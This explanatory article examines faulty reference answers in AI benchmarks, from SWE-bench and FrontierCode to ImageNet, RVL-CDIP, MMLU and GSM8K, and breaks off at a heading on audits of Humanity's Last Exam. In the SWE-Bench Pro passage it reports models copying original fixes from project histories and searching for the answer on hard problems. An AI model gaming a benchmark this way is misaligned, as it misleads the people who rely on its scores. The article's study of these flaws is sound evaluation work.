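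In the best-known MirrorCode result, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a program of about 16,000 lines that biologists use to work with evolutionary trees. The rebuild took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. The failed test covered an unusual case in a rarely used command that changes the dates attached to a tree.

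The benchmark requires every test to pass, so gotree remains unsolved. Epoch AI still describes the result as near-perfect and uses it as an example of what AI can already do. That seems right, since a biologist would probably never notice the difference. The failed test shows only that the old and new programs gave different answers. Someone would have to work out the correct dates to find out which program was wrong.

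The threshold also affects the overall result. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the developers' finding that 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run and four more had a run above 99%. AI therefore rebuilt 68% of the programs if a perfect run is required, or 84% if a run above 99% is enough. These figures combine the best runs of all the models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the top score for a single model in June was 56%, again for Claude Opus 4.7.

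Some of this success may come from memorisation. The programs are open source, so the models were probably trained on their code. A model that has memorised the code can reproduce quirks it never observed, which helps it pass an exact comparison with the original. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorisation. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did, which suggests that memorisation was not the main cause of their success, though Epoch AI does not rule out that it helped.

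### When a quirk is a requirement

People who use a program for years adapt to what it does, whether or not its developers intended it. Someone who has noticed that the line-counting tool misses the last line may have written a script that adds 1 to its answer. If a new version counts correctly, the script's total will be one too high. Once a program has enough users, someone will depend on each behaviour that users can observe, regardless of the documentation. Software engineers call this Hyrum's law, after Hyrum Wright. Engineers who replace such a program may therefore aim for "bug-for-bug compatibility", reproducing its faults on purpose. McKeeman's advice on retiring a compiler has the same aim.

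Details that look arbitrary can matter for the same reason. Clark reports that the program that gave AI the most trouble in MirrorCode was ruff, a tool that checks and reformats Python code. The same code can be laid out in many equally valid ways, but a team that replaces ruff needs the new tool to produce the same layout, because it doesn't want all its files to change at once. Yang, Lieret and colleagues similarly point out that few people need the eighth decimal digit of a calculation, but it could matter to someone working out a satellite's path.

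This is a strong argument for exact comparison when the new program will replace the old one. It is weaker when nobody depends on the behaviour, or when the behaviour does harm. If a damaged file always makes the original crash, a test of that crash can pass the filter, though hardly any user would want the replacement to crash too. The argument is also weaker when users have something better to rely on. Programmers who write C can appeal to the C standard when a compiler gets their program wrong, and a new compiler that copied the mistake would also get it wrong.

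It fails most clearly when people read the score as a measure of programming skill. ProgramBench's stated purpose is to measure how well AI models develop software. A good developer who noticed the missing last line would ask whether to keep it, but a model can't ask, and it loses marks if it follows the documentation. Yang, Lieret and colleagues also suggest using their method to train models. Models trained on such tests would earn rewards for copying bugs even where the documentation describes the correct behaviour.

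Keeping the exact comparison but examining the disagreements would avoid much of this. Reviewers couldn't check all 250,000 tests by hand, but they could start with those where several models give the same answer and the original gives a different one. Park and colleagues used a similar rule to find errors in the JavaScript standard. However, models trained on much the same code may share mistakes, so their agreement wouldn't prove the original wrong.

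## SWE-bench: tests written for one accepted fix

Most coding benchmarks ask for much less than a whole program, often a single function or a fix for one bug. They judge a model's code by running tests on it, and whoever wrote the tests usually had a particular solution in mind.

An early example is HumanEval, which OpenAI released in 2021. Each of its 164 problems describes a short Python function for the model to write. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) explains that HumanEval's developers wrote the problems by hand because the models had already trained on public code, which contains solutions to many existing exercises. Each problem has a reference solution and 7.7 tests on average.

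Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) found in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* that so few tests let many faulty programs through. They generated hundreds of new inputs for each problem and compared each model's output with the reference solution's. This required correct references, so they first rewrote all of them and compared the new versions with the originals. They found 18 defects. Ten were logic errors, five were failures on unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three made the program too slow.

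One of the faulty references, a function that checks whether a date is valid, was missing a pair of brackets and so rejected the 31st of every month, including 31 December 1999. None of the original tests exposed the error, so it hadn't affected any model's score. It would have lowered scores if Liu and colleagues had added their tests without repairing the reference. Extra tests catch more of a model's errors, but when the expected outputs come from a reference, they also let more of the reference's errors affect the score.

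With the new tests, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. Two open models that had scored no higher than ChatGPT on the original tests moved ahead of it, WizardCoder-CodeLlama by two problems and Phind-CodeLlama by six.

### From a bug report to a test

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) replaced hand-written exercises with repairs that programmers had made to real software on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. A user who finds a bug or wants a new feature describes it in an "issue". A contributor may then submit a "pull request", a proposed change to the code, often with tests. The project's maintainers review the change and merge it if they accept it.

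Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They ran each pull request's tests on the code before and after the change, and dropped any item in which no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 items. The accepted change to the program in each item is called the gold patch.

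A model receives the issue text and the code from before the repair, but not the gold patch or the tests. Its patch must pass the tests that failed before the gold patch and passed after it, without breaking tests that already passed. The median item has 51 tests of existing behavior, but 60% of items have only one test of the repair itself.

Jimenez and colleagues note that a model may solve the problem differently from the gold patch, but a different solution can pass only if the tests don't depend on the contributor's approach. Contributors write tests to check their own change, so they may call a new function by the name they chose for it. This does no harm in the project, where nobody has to write a second solution that passes the same tests. But the benchmark uses those tests to grade every other solution, so a correct one can fail because it gives the function a different name.

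Some items were clearly unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 items. The 500 that remained became SWE-bench Verified, which AI companies soon used as a standard measure of coding ability.

### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026 the best score on Verified was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. To find out whether the remaining failures were the fault of the models or the benchmark, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every fault they reported. The results appear in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026):

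| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check functions that the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| All flawed tasks | 59.4% | 82 |

The tests for the task pylint-4551 are too strict. The issue is a request for pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs, to read type hints, which programmers use to state what kind of value a variable holds. The contributor's solution added a function named `get_annotation`, and the test file begins by importing a function of that name, which the issue never mentions. If a model puts the same code in a function called `read_annotation`, the import fails and Python stops before testing any diagrams.

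In sympy-18199, the issue description covers only part of what the tests check. SymPy is a mathematics library, and its function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers *x* whose *n*th power leaves the same remainder as *a* when divided by *p*. According to the issue, the function misses a solution when *a* is divisible by *p*. For example, 289 is divisible by 17, so *x* = 0 is a solution for *a* = 289 and *p* = 17, but the function did not return it. The contributor fixed this and two other issues in one pull request. The gold patch may be entirely correct, but the tests cover all three issues, and the model is given only one. According to OpenAI, models often made the requested repair and then failed the tests for the other two.

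The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the 500. If none of them could be passed, a perfect model would score 83.6%, so the best score of 80.9% would have left almost no room for improvement. The model with that score failed about 95 tasks, and the flaws could have caused up to 82 of those failures.

At least 16.4% of the benchmark's tasks are flawed. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit 362 of the 500 tasks, but it is probably far below 59.4%. OpenAI chose tasks that o3 had trouble with, and tests that reject correct solutions cause such trouble. If 59.4% of all 500 tasks had such tests, there would be 297 flawed tasks, and the best model would have had to pass about 200 of them.

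Other estimates were lower. Epoch AI had put the share of flawed tasks at 5% to 10%. METR (2026) asked maintainers to review 31 patches for 27 issues, all of which had failed the tests, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This conflicts with the audit less than it seems to, because a patch can be wrong even if the tests are unfair, and the maintainers also judged code quality, so they could reject a patch that worked. With only 27 issues, the true rate could also be as high as about 19%.

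### When a model remembers the fix

When a test requires a name that the issue description doesn't mention, a model that remembers the gold patch can pass easily, but one that has only the description will find it nearly impossible. In django-14725, a task from the web framework Django, the tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had perhaps added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. Django did add it in 4.1, and the model knew this from its training data.

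GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, those 31 account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had gained in the previous six months. A model that had seen the fixes could therefore score six points higher than an equally capable model that hadn't. This doesn't show that memory produced the six-month gain, because older models may have remembered fixes too, and OpenAI documents recall for only one of the 31 tasks.

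OpenAI searched more widely for memorised fixes by having GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had the gold patch for each task and could change its approach over 15 turns, so another model checked that its prompts didn't reveal the answer. All three models reproduced parts of some tasks or their fixes. Given only a task's ID, Gemini output the corrected line of code and its position in the file. OpenAI published examples but no overall rate, so the extent of the problem is unknown.

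Jimenez and colleagues had looked for the same problem in 2023 by comparing models' results on issues from before and after the start of that year. Most models did about equally well on both, which the researchers found reassuring. But the best model in that comparison solved fewer than 5% of the issues, too few to show much about whether models were relying on memory.

After the audit, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified. It recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder cases of recall when it questioned models.

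### Incomplete fixes that pass

OpenAI had audited tasks that a model kept failing, a good way to find tests that reject correct work but unlikely to find tests that accept faulty work. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, looked for faulty patches that the tests had accepted. They took patches that three AI tools had written and that had passed Verified, which runs only the test files changed in the original pull request. When they ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of these patches failed.

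They then applied differential testing to the patches that had passed. Their tool, PatchDiff, uses a language model to write tests that give different results for the AI's patch and the gold patch. It found a difference for 29.6% of the patches. In one task, creating ordinary points in a certain SymPy mode raised an error saying that their coordinates were imaginary. The gold patch corrected the check for imaginary numbers. An AI tool's patch switched the check off in that mode, so SymPy also accepted points with imaginary coordinates. Both patches passed the benchmark's tests.

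A difference from the gold patch does not prove that the AI's patch is wrong. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand:

| Verdict on the AI's patch | Number of patches |
|---|---|
| Incorrect | 22 |
| Correct | 4 |
| Impossible to decide | 51 |

The undecided patches usually differed from the gold patch in a detail that the issue didn't specify. In one case, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed when a user saved a figure in a certain format. Both patches stopped the crash. When the user loaded the figure again, the gold patch kept the figure's drawing surface available, while the AI's patch left it empty. The issue didn't indicate which result the user wanted.

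From the inspected patches, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of all passing patches were incorrect, which raised the tools' scores by about six points. Adding all of PatchDiff's tests to the benchmark would catch the 22 incorrect patches, but it would also reject the 4 correct ones and turn every arbitrary choice in the gold patch into a requirement for the other 51. Someone has to decide which differences matter, and for two-thirds of these patches the issue doesn't give enough information to decide.

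### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro, developed by Scale AI, has longer and more realistic tasks, but it also draws them from the history of software projects. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, less than five months after making it, as The Stack reported in *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* gives the reasons. An automatic filter examined the 731 public tasks, along with models' attempts to solve them, and flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither review systematically covered the other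 445 tasks, so both may have missed some flaws.

As in Verified, many tests were too strict or checked things that the description left out. Some descriptions were misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the OpenLibrary project, where the description specified one space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions failed.

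The audit also found tests that covered too little of the requested feature, so incomplete fixes could pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. This was the largest disagreement between the two reviews. A missing test is probably harder to notice than an unfair one, because it doesn't make any attempt fail.

Models can pass some broken tasks. By July the best models passed 80.3% of the tasks and failed about 144. The agents' process found about 170 broken tasks, not counting those whose main fault was low coverage, so a model with that score must have passed at least 26 of them. It may have guessed what the tests required, or it may have known the fix. Some models had copied the fix from the record of a project's past changes, which led the analytics firm Artificial Analysis to drop Pro from its coding index in mid-June.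 Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found that nearly every model tested searched for the original fix on hard problems, even when no copy was available.

Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with another benchmark, DeepSWE, in its ranking of coding agents. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, then rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. According to The Decoder, Codex had scored only 31 on Pro but between 64 and 84 on other tests. Because the firm replaced the whole benchmark, the change may be due to copying, flawed tests or different tasks.

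OpenAI attributed the faults to the tasks' origins, because contributors and maintainers often decide what a change should do in long discussions, and the issue, the merged code and the tests may not match as a result. OpenAI recommended no replacement benchmark this time, but called for purpose-built benchmarks written by experienced programmers.

### Asking whether a maintainer would merge it

Maintainers judge a new patch by whether it solves the problem and whether they want the code in their project, not by how it compares with a gold patch. METR used this standard in March 2026, when four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by AI models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They would have rejected about half of the patches that had passed the tests, some for poor style and others for breaking other code or not fixing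 the problem.

A maintainer's decision is a fallible reference too. The maintainers also reviewed 47 gold patches, all of which their projects had merged, and accepted only 68%. METR's figure of one half already allows for this strictness. The maintainers estimated that the average gold patch was about 90% of the way to being ready, so many of the rejections were probably matters of taste. The review also differed from normal work because the reviewers couldn't run the projects' automatic checks and the models couldn't revise their patches after criticism, as a human contributor would.

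Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around the same question. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote its tasks, spending over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers list what a patch must do to be merged, and a patch that misses any of these "blockers" scores zero. Tests check the patch's behaviour, and a language model judges qualities such as readability.

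Several steps guard against SWE-bench's faults. On complex tasks, a language model adapts the tests to the names that a patch uses, so a solution to the pyreverse task could name its function `read_annotation` and still pass. Each task's author must also write a valid solution that differs from the reference, and loosen the grading if that solution fails. To catch false acceptances, the author then tries to pass with an incomplete solution, as a lazy programmer might.

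Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) gives a further reason not to rely on accepted patches. Audits often found unusual cases that the projects' own solutions handled badly, and an AI agent found a security hole in one of those solutions. The benchmark's reference solution now differs from the merged pull request in 80% of the tasks, though some of the differences may not be corrections.

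The new version also puts more weight on "thoroughness", meaning requirements that a model should work out for itself. If the description reports a bug in one place and the same bug exists in related code, the model should fix both. This resembles the fault in sympy-18199, where the tests covered problems that the description left out, but a careful programmer could find the second bug by reading the code and would have no reason to guess which other issues a contributor had resolved in the same pull request. The maintainer who writes the task decides which unstated requirements a model should be able to work out.

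A blocker can also reject code that works. Lu and colleagues describe a task that asks for a new function, `LOG_WARNING`, to print every warning in a program. For a warning of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The user sees the same text either way, but the patch fails. The maintainer has a good reason to want the function used for every line, because if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, the warning will be split between the file and the screen. Even so, the patch scores zero, the same as one that does nothing.

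Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer misclassified solutions than on other leading benchmarks, but elsewhere they give 81% as the reduction in false acceptances alone, compared with SWE-Bench Pro. Outsiders can't easily check either claim because Cognition keeps the tasks private. This is meant to stop models from training on the tasks and memorising fixes, which spoiled Verified, but it also prevents other engineers from auditing them as OpenAI audited Pro's. When version 2.0 appeared, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, and only Cognition can check how many of the marks it lost were deserved.

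## ImageNet: one label per picture

ImageNet is a collection of photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 classes, such as "pier", "hammer" or "school bus". That single label is the reference for the picture. Researchers train models on one set of pictures and score them on a separate validation set of 50,000, counting a prediction as correct if the model's first guess matches the label. The labels date from 2012, and accuracy on them is still the most commonly reported measure in computer vision, according to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026).

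### How a search term became a label

Nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind while looking at a picture, so ImageNet's builders asked annotators about one class at a time. They searched the internet for a class name, such as "pier", and asked annotators whether each resulting picture contained a pier. If it did, "pier" became its only label. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) gives examples of all three faults of a reference that this procedure produced.

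Some labels are wrong because the annotators saw one name in isolation. They accepted "passenger car" for a school bus and "quill" for a feather boa, although ImageNet has classes for school buses and feather boas.

Other labels are incomplete. One photograph of a desk has the label "monitor", but it also shows a keyboard, a mouse, a lamp and a desktop computer, which are all ImageNet classes. A model that answers "desktop computer" is scored as wrong, even though the answer is correct.

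ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and for "laptop" and "notebook", although their pictures look the same. The label depends on an incidental detail, the word the builders searched for, and a model must guess that word.

Models can guess the chosen label surprisingly often. Beyer and colleagues imagined a guesser that knows every correct class in a picture and picks one at random. On pictures labelled "desktop computer", it would match the label about 30% of the time, because most of these pictures also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Two of the best models matched the label 71% of the time. A model could do this for one class by always preferring it, but would then do worse on monitors and keyboards. The best models also outperformed the guesser across the whole range of 253 ambiguous classes. Presumably a search for "desktop computer" returns differently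 composed photographs from a search for "monitor", and the models learned to tell them apart.

### Relabelling the validation set

Beyer and colleagues relabelled the validation set by having several models propose classes for each picture and asking five people whether each proposed class was present. If all the models agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it without asking anyone, which left 24,889 pictures for people to check. Like McKeeman's comparison of compilers, this method misses any mistake that all the models share.

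The new labels accept any class that the picture shows. A gain of one point on the original labels went with a gain of about 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 points among the stronger half. When the best models disagreed with the original labels, the annotators agreed with the models more often than with the labels.

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) audited ten test sets of images, text and audio. They flagged labels that a trained model confidently rejected and showed each flagged item to five crowd workers. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers accepted it. On average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, ranging from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to about 10% for the sketches of QuickDraw. For ImageNet the figure was 5.8%, or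 2,916 pictures. These are minimum figures, because the method can't flag a wrong label that the model has learned to give.

Correcting ImageNet's labels did not change the ranking of the models. But on the mislabelled pictures alone, larger models matched the original labels more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected labels less often, which means they had a higher *m* in the score formula. Northcutt and colleagues found that if the share of mislabelled pictures rose by 6%, the small model ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 once the labels were corrected.

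### The re-annotation of August 2026

Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators to relabel all 50,000 pictures from scratch. The annotators first looked through each class and wrote down what it contained, because the names are often misleading. The class "tiger cat", for example, contains striped tabby cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers. They then drew a box around each object they noticed immediately. One snake labelled "Saharan horned viper" turned out to be a sidewinder, which looks nearly identical to non-experts. The annotators identified it by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

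They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, twice Northcutt and colleagues' minimum:

| What the picture shows | Original label correct | Original label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One ImageNet class | 57.4% | 5.5% |
| Several ImageNet classes | 30.6% | 2.8% |
| No ImageNet class | – | 3.8% |

The share of pictures with several classes depends on how closely people look. For *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), annotators selected every relevant label for 10,000 pictures. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports that slightly more than 21% of those pictures showed several classes. In the new annotation, the share was a third. Volkov and colleagues at first asked annotators to label every visible object, but dropped this when the results came to depend on how far each annotator zoomed in.

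Their results suggest that models trained on ImageNet have learned some of its mistakes. On correctly labelled pictures of a single class, EVA-02, which was trained on ImageNet's labels, scores 96.9%, while the general-purpose model GPT-5.4 scores 80.9%. On single-class pictures whose original label was wrong, EVA-02 gives the corrected class 35.6% of the time and GPT-5.4 46.1%. The comparison may favour GPT-5.4 slightly, because the annotators could see suggestions from similar models when they checked their work.

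The corrected labels can be wrong too. *Hard or Mislabeled?* compared them with Beyer and colleagues' labels and found that, for 86% of pictures, the two sets agree on whether the original label is right. The original label is wrong according to both sets for 3,008 pictures, and according to only one set for another 6,850.

### Choosing the pictures that models fail

Researchers have built many other benchmarks from ImageNet's pictures or its list of classes. Volkov and colleagues report that labelling errors in six of these are 1.7 to 5.8 times as common as in ImageNet. They had no corrected labels for the six benchmarks, so they used two models that tend to make different mistakes, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2. They looked only at pictures where both models gave the same answer. On ImageNet, this shared answer was wrong according to the corrected labels for 2% to 5% of pictures, depending on which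 classes were included. On the other benchmarks, it contradicted the stored label for 5% to 15%.

The ImageNet figure measures how often the two models make the same mistake, while the other figure combines such mistakes with wrong labels, so their ratio doesn't compare two rates of wrong labels. Subtracting the ImageNet figure from the other gives a minimum number of wrong labels, provided that the models are no more likely to make the same mistake on the other benchmarks than on ImageNet. The minimum is 5.8% (433 of 7,500 pictures) for ImageNet-A, which had the highest ratio, and 1.5% for ImageNet-R, which had the lowest. Both are below ImageNet's own 12%, so the estimate doesn't show that these benchmarks have more wrong labels than ImageNet.

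However, some of them probably contain more errors. When models do well on a benchmark, researchers often build a harder one from the items that models still get wrong. A model can fail on a picture because the picture is hard or because its label is wrong, and this method keeps both kinds of picture.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (November 2026) measured the effect by running 103 public image classifiers on ImageNet's validation set and checking the pictures they failed against Volkov and colleagues' labels. Leaving out the 2% of pictures on which the annotators were unsure, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. The published counts imply the following:

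| Pictures kept | Share of wrongly labelled pictures kept | Share of correctly labelled pictures kept | Wrong labels among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 11% |
| Those that one ResNet-50 fails | 59% | 19% | 28% |
| Those that all 66 classifiers in one group fail | 21% | 1.6% | 61% |

Keeping only the pictures that all 66 classifiers fail on removes most of the wrongly labelled pictures, but also nearly all of the correctly labelled ones. Only 11% of the remaining pictures have a correct label and show a single class that none of the models can name, which is what the builder of a hard benchmark wants.

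Each time the number of remaining pictures halves, the share of wrong labels grows by a factor of about 1.4. This rule, fitted to the 66 classifiers, predicted the results for two other families of models to within 2.4 percentage points on average. It was less accurate on new collections of pictures. On ImageNet-V2, a later replication of the validation set, it predicted that 46% of the pictures that all 66 classifiers failed would have wrong labels, but 67% did.

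The published benchmarks themselves vary a great deal:

| Benchmark | Wrong labels | Who checked |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 11% | Volkov and colleagues' annotators |
| ImageNet-Hard, pictures from ImageNet | 32% | Volkov and colleagues' annotators |
| ImageNet-Hard, pictures from other sources | 41% | One volunteer, 143 pictures |
| ImageNet-A | 10% | One volunteer, 140 pictures |

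ImageNet-Hard consists of pictures that the model CLIP got wrong in every one of 324 crops. It leaves out 2,280 such pictures with debatable labels, but an estimated 14.7% of the remaining labels are still doubtful. The volunteer's figures are probably too low, because the same person missed 4 of 14 wrong labels in a test with known answers.

ImageNet-A was also built from pictures that a model misclassified, yet its share of wrong labels is no higher than ImageNet's. The model chose among only 200 classes, which left fewer mistakes to collect. Applying a similar rule to ImageNet's own pictures of those classes still raised the share of wrong labels from 6.5% to 24%. But for ImageNet-A, people then picked out clear pictures of single objects, which presumably removed many of the wrong labels. The estimate is rough because the volunteer could not decide on another 60 pictures.

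### How far corrections move the scores

When *Hard or Mislabeled?* accepted corrected answers as well as the original labels, the best model's score on ImageNet-Hard's pictures from ImageNet rose by eight points. Most of that gain disappears if only classes that are really in the picture count as correct. On the pictures that contain an ImageNet class, the score then rises only from 64.3% to 65.3%. The model is now marked right on 26% of the pictures it had failed, but wrong on 13% of those it had passed, because its answer had matched a label for something that wasn't in the picture.

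Rankings change even less. When the researcher added corrected answers for the whole of ImageNet-Hard, the best score rose from 42.2% to 55.5%, but none of the top ten models moved by more than one place. On a sample of ImageNet-A, the best score rose only from 91.5% to 91.9%. This probably understates the real increase, because the corrections came from two AI judges that found only one of the 14 wrong labels the volunteer had found.

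Conclusions drawn from the scores can change even when the ranking of models stays the same. Researchers use such benchmarks to test whether a type of model does better on hard pictures than its ImageNet score predicts. Models trained on pairs of images and text scored 3.7 points below that prediction on ImageNet-Hard with the original answers, and 2.1 points above it with the corrected ones. But these models stayed below the prediction on the half of the benchmark that people had relabelled, so the reversal depends on the AI judges' corrections.

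### RVL-CDIP and the score of 98.8%

RVL-CDIP, a benchmark of scanned documents, shows more directly how models learn wrong labels. It consists of 400,000 pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. Its creators took the labels from an existing archive and published no definitions of the categories. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, wrote definitions, and seven student volunteers spent about two years checking every page against them. They found that 10.5% of the labels were faulty, with rates from 1.5% for résumés to 31% for letters. Most of the letters they moved to another category were memos.

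The best published score is 98.8%, by a model called LayoutLLM. Suppose the test set has the same error rate as the whole collection. Even if every mark that LayoutLLM lost was on a faulty label, it must have matched at least

(10.5 − 1.2) / 10.5 ≈ 89%

of the faulty labels. The assumption about the test set holds, because the review found 4,317 faulty labels among its 40,000 pages, or 10.8%, and the minimum is again 89%.

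Matching a faulty label is not always a mistake. Of those 4,317 pages, 640 fit several categories, including the one on the label, and 2,511 fit no category, so no answer would be right. The other 1,166 belong in a different category. LayoutLLM lost about 480 marks, so even if it lost all of them on those 1,166 pages, it gave the wrong category for at least 686, or 59% of them. The true share is probably higher, but only its developers can check, because they have not released the model.

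Larson and Leach could check LayoutLMv3, which they trained themselves on the original labels. On the 1,166 pages, it gave the original label 75.8% of the time and the corrected one 15.7%. It could give the original label on pages it had never seen because the errors follow patterns that also occur in the training set. For example, the collection contains a placeholder page that reads "image not available online", usually labeled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels classified every such test page as an advertisement, including 11 pages with other labels.

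Models also use clues unrelated to the type of document. During the lawsuits, the parties stamped an identification code on nearly every page, and pages with neighbouring numbers tend to have the same label. A classifier given only the codes is right 69% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. When Larson and Leach erased the codes from the test pages, image models lost 12 to 18 points on pages that fit no category, fit several or remained in doubt, but only 2 to 4 points on the rest. The codes therefore helped most on pages whose content gave little support for their labels. Near-copies may help too, since 35% of the test pages have one in the training set.

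Correcting the test labels also changed the order of the models near the top. Larson and Leach rescored the models on corrected labels and left out pages with no single right answer. LayoutLMv3's score fell from 94.8% to 94.6%, while a much simpler linear classifier that combines word counts with image features rose from 93.1% to 94.8% and overtook it. After both were retrained on corrected labels, LayoutLMv3 led again, with 97.5% to the linear classifier's 97.1%.

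The retraining also raised LayoutLMv3's accuracy on 1,002 mostly recent pages unrelated to the tobacco industry, from 83.7% to 97.2%. Nearly all of the gain came from handwritten pages. The versions trained on the original labels recognised 16% to 31% of them, and those trained on the corrected labels recognised 93%. Larson and Leach used the same definitions for the new pages as for the corrections, which could favour the retrained models. However, they included only unambiguous pages, and people rarely disagree about whether a page is handwritten.

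## Exam questions with one answer key

Checking an exam's answer key means solving the questions, each of which can take an expert hours, whereas anyone can check a picture's label by looking at the picture. Errors in the key mattered little while AI models knew much less than the people who wrote the questions, because the models made far more mistakes than the key contained. As models improved, faulty questions and keys accounted for a growing share of the marks they lost.

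### Two older exams, rechecked

MMLU has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, and was for years the exam that AI companies quoted most. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues checked a sample by hand. They judged whether each question and its options were clear and whether the key named the only right option, and they looked up the question's original source when they could find it. Their sample, MMLU-Redux, eventually covered 100 questions from each subject. They estimated that 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain an error, but in virology 57% did. They also tried to correct the errors automatically, but this was difficult even when they supplied the type of error.

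If models got no credit for faulty questions, the highest possible score on MMLU would be about 93.5%. The best models already scored above 90%, so the exam could hardly distinguish between them any more.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues revised fifteen popular benchmarks for *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) and found that label errors had hidden real failures. Leading models still got some elementary word problems wrong, but these mistakes were hard to notice among correct answers that were marked wrong because of errors in the keys.

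One of the fifteen was GSM8K, whose test set has 1,319 school mathematics problems. In March 2025 the same team released GSM8K-Platinum, a revision of the whole test set. They ran several leading models on the problems and read every question on which at least one model disagreed with the key. Of these 219 questions, they left 99 unchanged, corrected the key for 10 and removed 110, mostly because the wording was ambiguous.

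The revision separated two models that had been tied. On the original test, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B each made 45 errors. On the revised test, Claude made 2, a drop of 43, and Llama made 17, a drop of 28. Llama's answers had matched the faulty keys more often, which offset its extra mistakes on the sound questions.

### Why hard exams collect wrong keys

Once models did well on the older exams, researchers built harder ones by keeping only questions that models got wrong. As with ImageNet-Hard, this filter also keeps questions whose answer keys are wrong.

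Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Suppose a share *w* of the submitted questions have wrong keys, and models miss all of these. They also miss a share *q* of the sound questions. The share of wrong keys among the surviving questions is then

*w* / (*w* + (1 − *w*)*q*)

Take 1,000 submitted questions, of which 5%, or 50, have wrong keys. All 50 survive. If models miss 20% of the 950 sound questions, 190 of those survive too. The exam then has 240 questions, and 50 of them, about 21%, have wrong keys. The share grows as models improve:

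| Sound questions that models miss | Wrong keys among the surviving questions |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 5% | 51% |

The effect is weaker if models sometimes give the same wrong answer as the key, through a lucky guess or a common misconception. If they did so on half of the wrongly keyed questions, 12% of the surviving questions in the example would have wrong keys, instead of 21%.

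*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents 2,500 questions written by nearly 1,000 specialists. A question could enter the exam, known as HLE, only if leading models failed it. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempted questions, and the models failed about 13,000 of them. If 5% of the 70,000 had wrong answer keys and all of those passed the filter, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000, or 27%.

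Human reviewers were supposed to remove bad questions at the next stage, but according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

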